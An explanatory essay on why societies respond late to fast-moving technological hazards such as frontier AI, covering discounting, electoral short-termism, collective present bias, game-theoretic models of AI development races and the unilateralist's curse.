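# Why societies may respond too late to fast-moving technological hazards

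## What it means for a society to be shortsighted about a hazard

Societies often act on a technological danger only once it has become hard to control. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have mostly studied this delay in slow problems such as climate change, pension shortfalls and the loss of species, where much of the harm comes decades after the decision. People now make the same complaint about technologies that change within a year or two, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Different causes of delay need different remedies. Someone who blames indifference to the future may want a parliamentary committee for the future, but that would do little for a country that already cares and is afraid to act before its rivals do.

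### Being shortsighted and being late

Attending to the near term is often sensible, so the charge of shortsightedness needs a definition. A city that spends its money on a current flood, for example, has done nothing wrong. The political theorist Simon Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, reserves the term "harmful short-termism" for two kinds of case. In the first, people or their representatives take a course that does them no harm at first, or even benefits them, but later harms them so much that they end up worse off overall. An example is a country that commits itself to an energy system that will foreseeably cost more than an alternative. In the second, one generation breaches its duties to those who come after it, though philosophers disagree about what those duties are. Someone who thinks we owe our descendants only enough for a decent life will accept many choices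 that someone who believes in equality between generations would condemn.

Collective shortsightedness resembles people damaging their own later interests. A group is shortsighted when it gives up a larger later benefit for a smaller present one, even though it would, on reflection, rank the later benefit higher given the information it had. A poor household that spends everything on this month's food may not be shortsighted, because it may well rank this month higher, and be right to. Caney similarly allows in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* that poverty and insecurity give people good reason to look no further than tomorrow.

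A response is late when it comes after the point at which it would have cost least. Lateness differs from shortsightedness and is easier to establish, because it depends on dates and costs rather than on what anyone knew or wanted.

A society can respond late to a hazard without having been shortsighted, as the history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows. Manufacturers adopted these gases in the early twentieth century for refrigeration, where they replaced highly dangerous ones. Caney recounts that scientists discovered only in the 1970s that CFCs eroded the ozone layer. The cheapest time to choose another refrigerant had passed decades earlier, so the response could only be late. But no one had been shortsighted before the discovery, because someone buying a refrigerator in 1935 could not have considered a harm that nobody knew about.

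Caney lists ignorance of the future first among fourteen causes of short-termism. This is partly reasonable, since a government can decide how hard to look ahead, and one of his remedies is an independent council that would report on long-term trends. But ignorance of the future and lack of concern for it need different remedies. More concern for future generations would not by itself have revealed what CFCs did to the ozone layer, whereas more research in atmospheric chemistry might have. A society can also move from one failing to the other over the same hazard. People emitted greenhouse gases from the middle of the nineteenth century without knowing what the gases did to the climate. After the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, governments could hardly claim ignorance, but emissions kept rising.

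### What a later harm weighs today

Whether a group has given the future too little weight depends on how much weight it should have given. Economists express this weight with a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit one year away counts relative to the same benefit now. If d is 0.9, then 100 pounds a year from now counts as 90 today, and 100 pounds two years from now counts as 81. A benefit t years away has a weight of d^t.

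Governments openly discount future benefits. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, set a rate of 3.5% a year, which makes d about 0.966. A benefit three years away then keeps 90% of its weight and a benefit thirty years away about 36%. Only half a percentage point of the 3.5 reflects a pure preference for having things sooner. Two points rest on the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them, and one point is an allowance for unpredictable catastrophe.

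The argument that future harms matter less because people will be richer fails where the harm itself would make them poorer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, recommended a discount rate of 3% for ordinary projects but 1.5% for those that insure society against severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026).

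With a discount factor in hand, one can write down a test for prevention. Let C be the cost of a protective measure today, t the number of years until the harm would strike, p the amount by which the measure cuts the probability of the harm, and L the loss if it happens. Paying C now is worthwhile if

C < d^t × p × L

Suppose the measure costs 1 billion and cuts the probability of a 500 billion loss by one percentage point. Before discounting, it is worth 1% of 500 billion, or 5 billion. Setting d = 0.9 discounts the future much more steeply than the Treasury does. If the harm is three years away, the weight is 0.729 and prevention is worth about 3.6 billion, so the society should pay for it. If the harm is thirty years away, the weight is about 0.042 and prevention is worth only about 0.2 billion, less than it costs. At sufficiently low discount rates, prevention is worth paying for in the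 thirty-year case too.

| Discounting | Worth of prevention, harm in 3 years | Worth of prevention, harm in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 3.6 billion | 0.2 billion |
| 3.5% a year | 4.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 1.5% a year | 4.8 billion | 3.2 billion |

With thirty years to go, a society would refuse if its d were below about 0.95, which is not far from the figure the Treasury used. With three years to go, it would have to be much more impatient to refuse, with a d below about 0.58. It would then count a loss next year as little more than half as bad as the same loss today, and few people would defend that on reflection.

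In 1981 someone asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, what he would do about the long-term funding of Social Security, the American public pension. Caney writes that Stockman reportedly saw no reason to use up "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem in 2010". Ordinary impatience is enough to explain the remark, since the problem was twenty-nine years away. Stockman would have had to deal with a problem due in 1984 himself.

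Nearly everyone whom a disaster in three years would hurt is alive now, and in a democracy most of the adults among them can vote. Much writing on the subject starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas's observation that the unborn have no lobby, which applies more to distant disasters, because more of their victims are not yet born.

Ordinary impatience can explain why a society neglects a distant harm, but it can hardly explain the neglect of one a few years away, so a fast hazard needs a further explanation. Perhaps the people in charge are far more impatient than the public. A minister who expects to leave office in eighteen months may give almost no weight to anything after that. Or perhaps they doubt the danger. If the measure cuts the probability by one in five hundred instead of one in a hundred, it fails the test even at three years and even at the Treasury's rate, and nobody can measure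 p that finely for a new technology. The dispute over whether pure impatience is ethical (Caney thinks it is not) hardly matters over a few years, because removing pure impatience from the Treasury's rate raises the three-year weight only from 0.902 to 0.915.

The test treats the loss as a sum of money, which works poorly for irreversible harm. Freeman and Groom recommend other methods for such harm. They also advise against using a standard discount rate for projects large enough to transform the economy.

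### What makes a hazard fast, and who decides

A hazard is fast when it grows substantially within the time an institution needs to decide and act. If a danger doubles every six months and a legislature needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force, the danger will be sixteen times as large when the law takes effect as it was when drafting began. If the same danger doubled every twenty years, it would grow by only about 7% in that time, and the delay would matter little. An agency that could act within a month would find even the faster-growing danger manageable.

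Most of the theory on societal shortsightedness was developed for slow-moving hazards. Thomas Hale's book *Long Problems*, as the Blavatnik School of Government describes it, deals with problems like climate change whose consequences unfold over many generations. Caney's *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations* also includes pandemics and the regulation of new technology, but treats them as matters of what we owe to future people, which is an odd way to approach a danger that may arrive before the next election. The political theorist Jonathan White, according to Mills (2025) in *Democracy in an age of emergencies*, thinks the future now feels very close, and that out-of-control technology is among the crises that press people into making irrevocable decisions quickly. If he is right, a society may see a fast-moving hazard clearly, and acting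 too hastily may be as much of a risk as neglecting it.

A society contains many decision-makers, each with its own discount factor, estimate of p, and share of C and L. Voters choose governments. Legislators write statutes with the next election in mind. Agencies turn those statutes into rules, and Caney points out that short audit periods and short-term performance targets push officials to seek quick results. Companies build the technology and often know the most about it, but investors and customers judge them quarterly or yearly. States bargain with one another under no higher authority.

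For that reason, a group can make a worse choice than any of its members would. If the loss from the harm three years away falls equally on ten countries and d is 0.9, prevention is worth 3.6 billion to the ten together but only 0.36 billion to each. The measure costs 1 billion, so no country gains by paying for it alone, though each would gain if another country paid. The result is free riding, in which countries leave others to pay for protection they would benefit from anyway. It can prevent the measure from being adopted even though none of the ten is ignorant or unusually impatient.

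A group may also fail to act consistently over time. A government can rarely bind its successors, and Caney notes that other governments know this. They may refuse to join a costly effort because the country proposing it could drop out after its next election. Even when all the voters in a group are patient, if they disagree about how patient to be, their collective decisions may show present bias, which means giving extra weight to the immediate moment.

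### Four explanations and where they part

Four views of late response have serious defenders.

- Politics undervalues future harm: voters and politicians give later damage less weight than they would on reflection, a claim that MacKenzie (2021), in *Future publics*, examines as the "democratic myopia thesis".
- Rivalry forces risks that nobody wants: a company or state that holds back alone loses ground to those that do not, so all of them press on.
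- Institutions are too slow: people may care and may even agree, but laws and agencies change more slowly than the technology, and by the time its harms are known it has become hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma).
- Waiting and correcting is often wise: early rules rest on guesses and cost real benefits, so a society usually does better to learn from small failures and repair them, provided that the harm is not irreversible.

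The views can all be true of different hazards, or of one hazard at different times. They pull apart on three questions of fact.

One question is whether impatience causes societies to respond too late. If it does, we would expect people to delay preventing a harm even when they understand that it is near and likely, can prevent it at a reasonable cost, and have no rival to worry about. If they readily pay to prevent it, something other than impatience explains late responses to fast-moving hazards.

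Another question is whether rivals can hold back together. If the rivalry view is right, competitors should break their promises of restraint once they benefit from doing so, unless someone can check compliance and punish violations. A record of competitors who stopped in time and did not resume would be strong evidence against the more pessimistic versions of that view.

The two sides also disagree about whether warnings lead to action in time. Those who blame slow institutions expect to find that usable warnings come early and effective measures come late, and that this delay does more harm as the technology speeds up. Those who defend waiting expect to find that many warnings were wrong, and that most of the real dangers were still small enough to fix when people finally acted.

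## The view that politics undervalues future harm

The best argument for blaming politics for late responses is that elections reward politicians for the wrong things, so even a conscientious politician who wants to stay in office will spend too little on prevention. This argument does not assume that voters are foolish or ministers callous.

### What prevention does for the politician who pays for it

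A mayor with a four-year term might govern a town where the river has a 2% chance of flooding badly in any year. A flood barrier would take two years to build and would last for fifty. The town would have about a 64% chance of needing it during those fifty years, but only about a 4% chance of needing it in the two years between completion and the next election. A mayor who built it would therefore almost certainly face voters after raising taxes for a barrier that had not yet stopped a flood.

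A mayor who pays for flood defences may get little credit even if a flood comes, because residents will see a high river and dry streets, and nobody can show them which houses would have been under water. The philosopher Tyler John argues in a talk on political short-termism that voters save effort by judging governments on the recent past instead of speculating about the future, which pushes politicians towards gains that people can see before they vote. Writing for the politics site Good Authority, a researcher who studied American disaster spending guesses at other reasons why prevention earns little credit, but admits to having no direct evidence for them. Voters may not know that the spending happened, may prefer a cheque to protection they share with everyone else, or may credit the wrong politician.

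Preventive measures also depend on later governments continuing them. MacKenzie argues that politicians hesitate to spend on distant benefits because their successors may not share their aims. Ogami's review of 57 empirical and experimental studies, *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (2024), finds this plausible but notes that MacKenzie offers no substantial evidence for it. The argument probably applies more to inspectorates and vaccine stockpiles, which a new minister can cut in one budget, than to flood barriers, which later governments are unlikely to pull down.

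Suppose that a ban on building on the flood plain would protect the town better than a barrier. The ban would cost ten developers 5 million each and save 100,000 residents 1,000 each, so the town would gain 50 million overall. A developer with 5 million at stake will hire lawyers and pay for campaigns, but few residents will spend an evening on the issue to save 1,000. The standard real example is fossil fuel companies' resistance to climate laws.

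This view predicts that governments will do less about the future as an election approaches. Some of the studies that Ogami reviews found this. In one sample of 125 countries, ruling parties produced fewer new environmental laws and regulations in the year before a legislative election. But other researchers found that election years had no effect on carbon dioxide emissions in rich countries, or on local politicians' willingness to invest in infrastructure in Canada.

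In the US House of Representatives, by contrast, members who received a lot of oil and gas money tended to vote against environmental laws for most of the election cycle, but for them shortly before an election, when the public was watching. Elections seem to have limited the lobby's influence here, so longer terms might have made things worse.

The evidence that electoral security helps is somewhat better. Pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States suggest that governments accept costs now for benefits later when they are unlikely to lose the next election. Rich democracies with less electoral competition also have higher petrol taxes. But Ogami concludes that politicians sometimes accept this trade-off even when competition is fierce.

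The argument from short terms of office also weakens as hazards get faster, because a disaster due in three years may strike before a newly elected mayor faces the voters again. *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models an incumbent in roughly this position. She loses office if disaster strikes, but voters may also punish her for precautions they later judge unnecessary and wasteful. A fast hazard makes her fear the disaster more, but it doesn't help her prove afterwards that the precautions were needed.

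### Why sensible voters might punish prevention

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, give a mathematical model in which fully rational voters re-elect incumbents at very high rates, even though they are certain that those incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for voters. They would also punish an incumbent who spent more. Voters behave this way because they don't know politicians' motives, while politicians know their own.

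A hypothetical example illustrates how this kind of distrust can work. Suppose that 80 of every 100 mayors are honest and 20 want to enrich a friend in the construction business. Honest mayors build a flood barrier only when the town needs one, in 10% of cases, while corrupt mayors build one in 60% of cases. Voters cannot judge the need themselves, and years without a flood look the same whether or not the town needed the barrier.

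The honest mayors then build 8 barriers and the crooked ones build 12. A mayor who has built a barrier therefore has a 40% chance of being honest, compared with 80% for an unknown challenger, so it makes sense to vote the builder out. A mayor who has built nothing has a 90% chance of being honest, so it makes sense to keep that one.

Honest mayors who foresee this will build less often. If they halve their building, they put up 4 barriers while crooked mayors put up 12, and the probability that a builder is honest falls to 25%. Voters then have more reason to distrust any mayor who builds, which discourages honest mayors further. Voters may know that honest mayors are now leaving towns exposed, but electing a different mayor won't help, because the new one will face the same suspicion.

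The town in this example is collectively shortsighted even though nobody in it is impatient or doubts that floods are dangerous, which is why the argument is so strong. Lectures on the importance of the future would therefore achieve nothing, but a trusted outside engineer who could certify that the barrier was needed might help a good deal.

According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), voters are unlikely to object to prevention spending that is not wasteful, that both parties support, and that officials explain as a way to avoid catastrophic losses. Voters then have much less reason to suspect that the spending is a favour to a friend, so the same logic suggests that the model should fail in such cases.

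In other models, more of the blame lies with voters. In *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024), voters are inclined to dismiss the severity of climate change, and politicians who want to win office go along with them even when their own information contradicts this view. Trust in government matters a great deal in this model too. The model also implies a trade-off for scientists and campaigners, since blunt warnings may push people further into denial.

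When an incumbent loses votes after a disaster, it is hard to tell from the results whether voters are blaming her for the disaster or responding to what they learned about her. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) points out that a disaster changes what voters can learn about an incumbent, so rational voters may change their votes even if they blame nobody for the disaster itself. In *To Act or not to Act?*, the incumbent even serves voters better when they judge her by the past than when they look ahead.

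### How patient and impatient people make an inconsistent group

Even without any distrust, a government that gave each citizen's wishes equal weight might keep putting off prevention, because citizens differ in how patient they are.

For example, a group might have two members, an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5 and a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9. The group values a future benefit at the average of its worth to each member.

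| Periods until the benefit | Weight for the impatient person | Weight for the patient person | Weight for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 |

If the group can have 10 now or 14 in the next period, it takes the 10, because the 14 is worth 14 × 0.70 = 9.8. If both options are one period further away, the 10 is worth 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 and the 14 is worth 14 × 0.53 = 7.42, so the group prefers to wait for the 14. But if it plans to wait and then decides again when the next period arrives, it will face the original choice and take the 10.

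Alone, the impatient person would always take the 10 and the patient person would always wait for the 14. The group wavers because the impatient person hardly cares about anything several periods away and so has little influence on choices about it. The weight the group gives a future payoff falls by 30% over the first period of delay, then by about 24%, then by about 19%, and eventually by close to the patient person's 10% per period. The group therefore has a present bias that neither member has. A government with this bias could decide every year to start protecting its citizens the following year, and so keep putting it off.

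Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that a group is biased towards the present whenever it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, provided that the members value each period's benefits in the same way and that at least two people with different discount factors have some weight. The bias can be large. If discount factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group would give a benefit t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). It would value a benefit one period away half as much as the same benefit now, but a benefit eleven periods away only about 8% less than one ten periods away.

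They also proved a more general theorem that does not depend on adding up utilities, and they kept it in the published 2015 version.

- Each member discounts at a steady rate of their own, and all of them face one common stream of benefits over several periods.
- The group ranks these streams by a smooth collective utility function. ("Smooth" here means twice continuously differentiable.)
- The group respects unanimity, so if every member prefers one stream to another, the group does too.
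- The group is time-consistent: its ranking of two streams doesn't change when both move later by the same amount, and it doesn't depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

A group can meet all these conditions only by adopting one member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, the group must adopt that member's preferences entirely, which makes that member a dictator in the theorem's sense. Any group that respects unanimity and gives weight to two people with different discount factors must be time-inconsistent.

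The pair could not avoid this by agreeing to use 0.7 for ever, because they would then reject some changes that both of them want. Suppose a change to the budget adds 47 units of benefit now, removes 140 in the next period and adds 100 in the one after. It is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 to the impatient person and 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 to the patient one, so both want it. At a fixed factor of 0.7 it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the group would turn it down. A fixed average would work for the choice between 10 and 14, which involves only a single benefit at a single date. The impossibility arises only for streams of benefits over more than two periods, but a programme of prevention is normally such a stream.

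Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting over spending plans can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers plan B to plan A, another prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. This can happen when there are at least three voters who value each period's benefits alike and no majority shares a discount factor.

One objection is that the theorem requires too much of a group. Millner and Heal (2015) distinguish two properties in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*. They use "time consistency" to mean that a plan that is best today remains best at every later date. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when every date in the problem shifts by the same amount. An individual with a constant discount rate has both properties, but a group may have to give up one of them.

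If the pair kept the weights it used to make its plan, 0.5 for the impatient person and 0.9 for the patient one, the comparison in the next period would still be 7.0 against 7.42, and the group would stick to the plan. The reversal happens because the two people are given equal weight again. An elected government can hardly avoid resetting the weights in this way, since voters would not accept having their votes count for less at the next election because they were impatient at the last one. An assembly that decides afresh each time is therefore likely to break its plans unless something binds it to them.

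Mixed patience can explain why a society wavers over a close decision, but it is a poor explanation for rejecting a measure worth much more than it costs. In the example, the group changes its mind only if the later benefit is between about 13.2 and 14.3. At both dates, it refuses smaller benefits and accepts larger ones. The earlier measure against a harm three years away costs 1 billion and is worth 5 billion before discounting. The pair would give that benefit a weight of 0.427 and value it at about 2.1 billion, so even this rather impatient group would pay for the measure.

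### When a greater danger weakens the case for prevention

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a higher risk of human extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. People discount the future partly because they may not live to enjoy it. Those who care about their descendants can discount less for this reason, because their children will still be there, but extinction would kill the children too. In the paper's model, if the population is constant and there is no other reason to discount, the discount factor of a family line or a benevolent planner is 1 − M, where M is the perceived yearly risk of extinction.

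If each year that humanity survives is worth u, the expected value of the whole future is then

u + (1 − M)u + (1 − M)²u + … = u/M

With a yearly risk of 1%, the future is worth 100u. Permanently cutting that risk to 0.9% raises the value to about 111u, a gain of 11 years' worth of human life. With a yearly risk of 10%, the future is worth 10u, and cutting the risk to 9.9% raises it by about 0.1u. The same 0.1-percentage-point cut is worth roughly 110 times less in the more dangerous world because humanity would probably not last long enough to benefit much from it.

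Growiec and Prettner think this helps to explain why societies invest too little in protection against climate change, pandemics and advanced AI. They describe a vicious circle in which people who recognise a danger become more impatient, invest less in preventing it, and so make it worse.

Much of the result depends on the formula's assumption that the risk is the same every year forever. Suppose instead that humanity faces a single danger, and that life is fairly safe afterwards if it survives. Let q be the probability that the danger kills everyone and V the value of the future if it does not. The expected value is (1 − q)V, so cutting q by one percentage point gains 0.01V, whether q starts at 2% or at 60%. If the yearly risk afterwards is 1%, V is 100u and the gain is one year of human life. A higher risk from a passing danger is therefore no reason to spend less on a given reduction.

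How persuasive the paradox is therefore depends on which kind of danger people think they face. Someone who expects the risk from advanced AI to pass once engineers learn to control it has no reason to accept the paradox. It is more persuasive to someone who expects every new generation of AI to be as dangerous as the last, since surviving one would only lead to the next.

Even a permanent risk of extinction has only a modest effect over a few years. A yearly risk of 10%, which is extremely high, gives a discount factor of 0.9, and at that factor preventing the harm three years away was still well worthwhile. People would have to believe the yearly risk was more than 42% for this kind of impatience alone to make the society refuse to prevent the harm.

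Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. This exception covers most proposals for prevention, since hardly anyone proposes to pay for measures they expect to fail. The model deals with how people discount the future and does not include a decision about spending on prevention, so it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Fear of extinction may make people less willing to invest in the future generally, but it gives them little reason to refuse a measure they think will work soon.

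### What the view predicts

If impatient voters are the problem, support for prevention should fall when a harm is further in the future, even if its size and probability stay the same. If distrust is the problem, the delay should matter less, and support should rise when someone voters trust confirms that the spending is necessary. Both explanations predict that politicians will gain few votes from prevention, but the findings so far conflict. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness, while *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it.

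If organised interests are the reason governments do too little to prevent future harm, prevention should be weakest where those who would lose from it are few and rich, and it should improve when the public is paying attention. A government with a safe majority might do no better than one worried about losing power, because lobbyists can influence both.

The theorem about groups predicts that governments will readily adopt protective measures that start in a few years, then postpone them as the date approaches, even if nobody has learned anything new. It predicts less postponement in groups whose members are equally patient. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested the underlying bias on people who made choices for others. A test outside the laboratory would have to rule out ordinary reasons for delay, such as a measure costing more than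 expected.

All versions of this view based on impatience or short terms of office imply that governments will give far more attention to a near danger than to a distant one of the same size. If governments respond just as late to harms three years away as to those thirty years away, impatience cannot be the main reason.

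## The view that rivalry forces risks nobody wants

Rivalry can delay the response to a danger three years away even when everyone involved is patient, honest and well informed. If this view is right, urging such people to care more about the future would achieve little.

### Leaving the bill to others

Free riding, which stopped the ten countries in the earlier example from paying for prevention, can cause this delay even without a race. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a country can pay 1 for a measure worth 10 to the world, such as monitoring farms for new strains of flu, but gets only 5% of the benefit. It would gain 0.5 and pay 1, so it declines. If twenty such countries all took the measure, each would pay 1 and receive 10. But any one of them could drop out, saving 1 and losing only 0.5, so promises alone may not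 keep them all paying.

Olson expected small groups to be better at providing shared benefits, partly because a member with a large enough share may pay for everyone. If spending 1 produced a total benefit of 10, a country that got 15% of the benefit would receive 1.5, so it would gain even if it paid alone. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, in a few large countries, so free riding is probably a weaker explanation there than for climate change. Competition is a further problem because a developer that skips precautions may also win something its rival would otherwise have had.

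### Two kinds of race

In a hypothetical race, two developers must each choose between testing a new system carefully and rushing it out. The table gives their payoffs in two versions of the race.

| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One rushes | 4 for the one that rushes, 1 for the other | 3 for the one that rushes, 1 for the other |
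| Both rush | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer always does better by rushing. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that rushes. Both developers therefore rush and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were careful. Promises don't help, because a developer who believes the other's promise still gains by breaking its own. An enforced fine of more than 1 for rushing would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Both developers would then be careful and get 3, and neither would have to pay the fine.

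In the assurance game, each developer does better by being careful if the other is careful too, so nobody needs to be punished. Each developer only needs enough confidence in the other. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, the expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from rushing. Being careful is better when p is more than one half. An inspector who could show each developer what the other was doing might be enough, even without the power to impose fines.

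A shared danger can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the second game. Suppose that if either developer rushes, both risk a disaster that lowers each one's expected payoff by 1.5. A lone rusher would then get 2.5, less than the 3 each gets when both are careful. But if one developer rushes, the other still does better by rushing too, because the danger is already present and rushing brings 0.5 instead of −0.5. Fear of disaster therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

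*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two competing firms. When the risk is low compared with the profits, a firm keeps developing no matter what its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause provided that all his competitors joined it. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that as well. Their answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, since developers in either game prefer everyone pausing to everyone racing. The games differ in what a developer would do once its rival had actually stopped.

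People disagree in the same way about racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They reply that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing also count against it. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI.

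### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how dangerous such a race could become. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

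A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, spread evenly between 0 and µ. If µ is small, cutting safety matters more for winning than capability does.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so that all of them choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous, but that only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

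s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
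| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When five fully hostile teams know nothing, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.04. If all five took every precaution, each would expect 0.2, so they end up with a fifth of what they could have expected even though none of them has made a mistake.

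Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but cutting safety improves its chances just as much as before. Extra teams can reduce the risk, however, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

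In this model, knowing more about the competitors' capabilities also raises the risk. A leader who can see a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead, but can keep them if the lead is comfortable. Armstrong and his co-authors find that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is.

The highest figures for risk depend on extreme enmity. Five ignorant teams with µ = 1 would be perfectly safe if e were 0.2 or less, and it is hard to believe that most engineers would find a competitor's success about as bad as a catastrophe. But some people do talk about rival countries this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone who believes that has an e close to 1, or even higher.

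The model also assumes a single winner, which may not be true of AI. Writers for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argue that competition in AI has no finish line and that rivals copy each other very quickly. If this makes a lead less valuable, rivals have less reason to take risks for it.

### When rivals can see and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot react to what the others do. Real companies watch each other for years, and openness looks more promising in models that allow for this.

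In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing makes a firm more profitable but raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm that is still advancing therefore compares the growth rate of its future profits with the rate at which it risks losing them all.

In one of the paper's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. If the two firms always split the market evenly, they stop advancing once the rate of disaster also reaches 0.3. If the firm that is ahead takes a larger share, firms that are level have an extra reason to advance. With one plausible-looking setting for this effect, they may continue until the rate of disaster reaches 0.8. Competition accounts for the whole difference, because the firms are equally patient and know equally much about the danger in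 both cases.

If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If firms take long enough to find out, the one that stops first is left behind for too long, and both may race until disaster strikes. Racing to disaster is also the only equilibrium when each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. In an equilibrium, neither firm would gain by changing its plan alone.

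In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low, keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high, and may do either if it is in between. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

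But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they could keep racing at a level of risk far higher than the public would accept. Hidden progress also makes restraint harder, because a firm that can conceal its latest technology for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Impatience and rivalry also interact. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more patient firms are more likely to hold back, though patience alone isn't enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to separate three causes of the pressure to race: discounting the future, imposing the danger on others, and wanting to beat a rival.

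People may not calculate as the firms in these models do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that fell only on the person who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The paper concludes that unsafe choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and not only from a taste for risk. A two-player game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that competition can make people careless even when only they would bear the harm.

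### One optimist is enough

Even without competition, a group can take a risk that most of its members oppose. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a step that affects the rest. If they all act on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

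Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a dangerous AI model, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. With two laboratories it would be 19%, and with twenty it would be 88%, because the laboratory that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much.

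The 65% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and if they always were, the chance would be only 10%.

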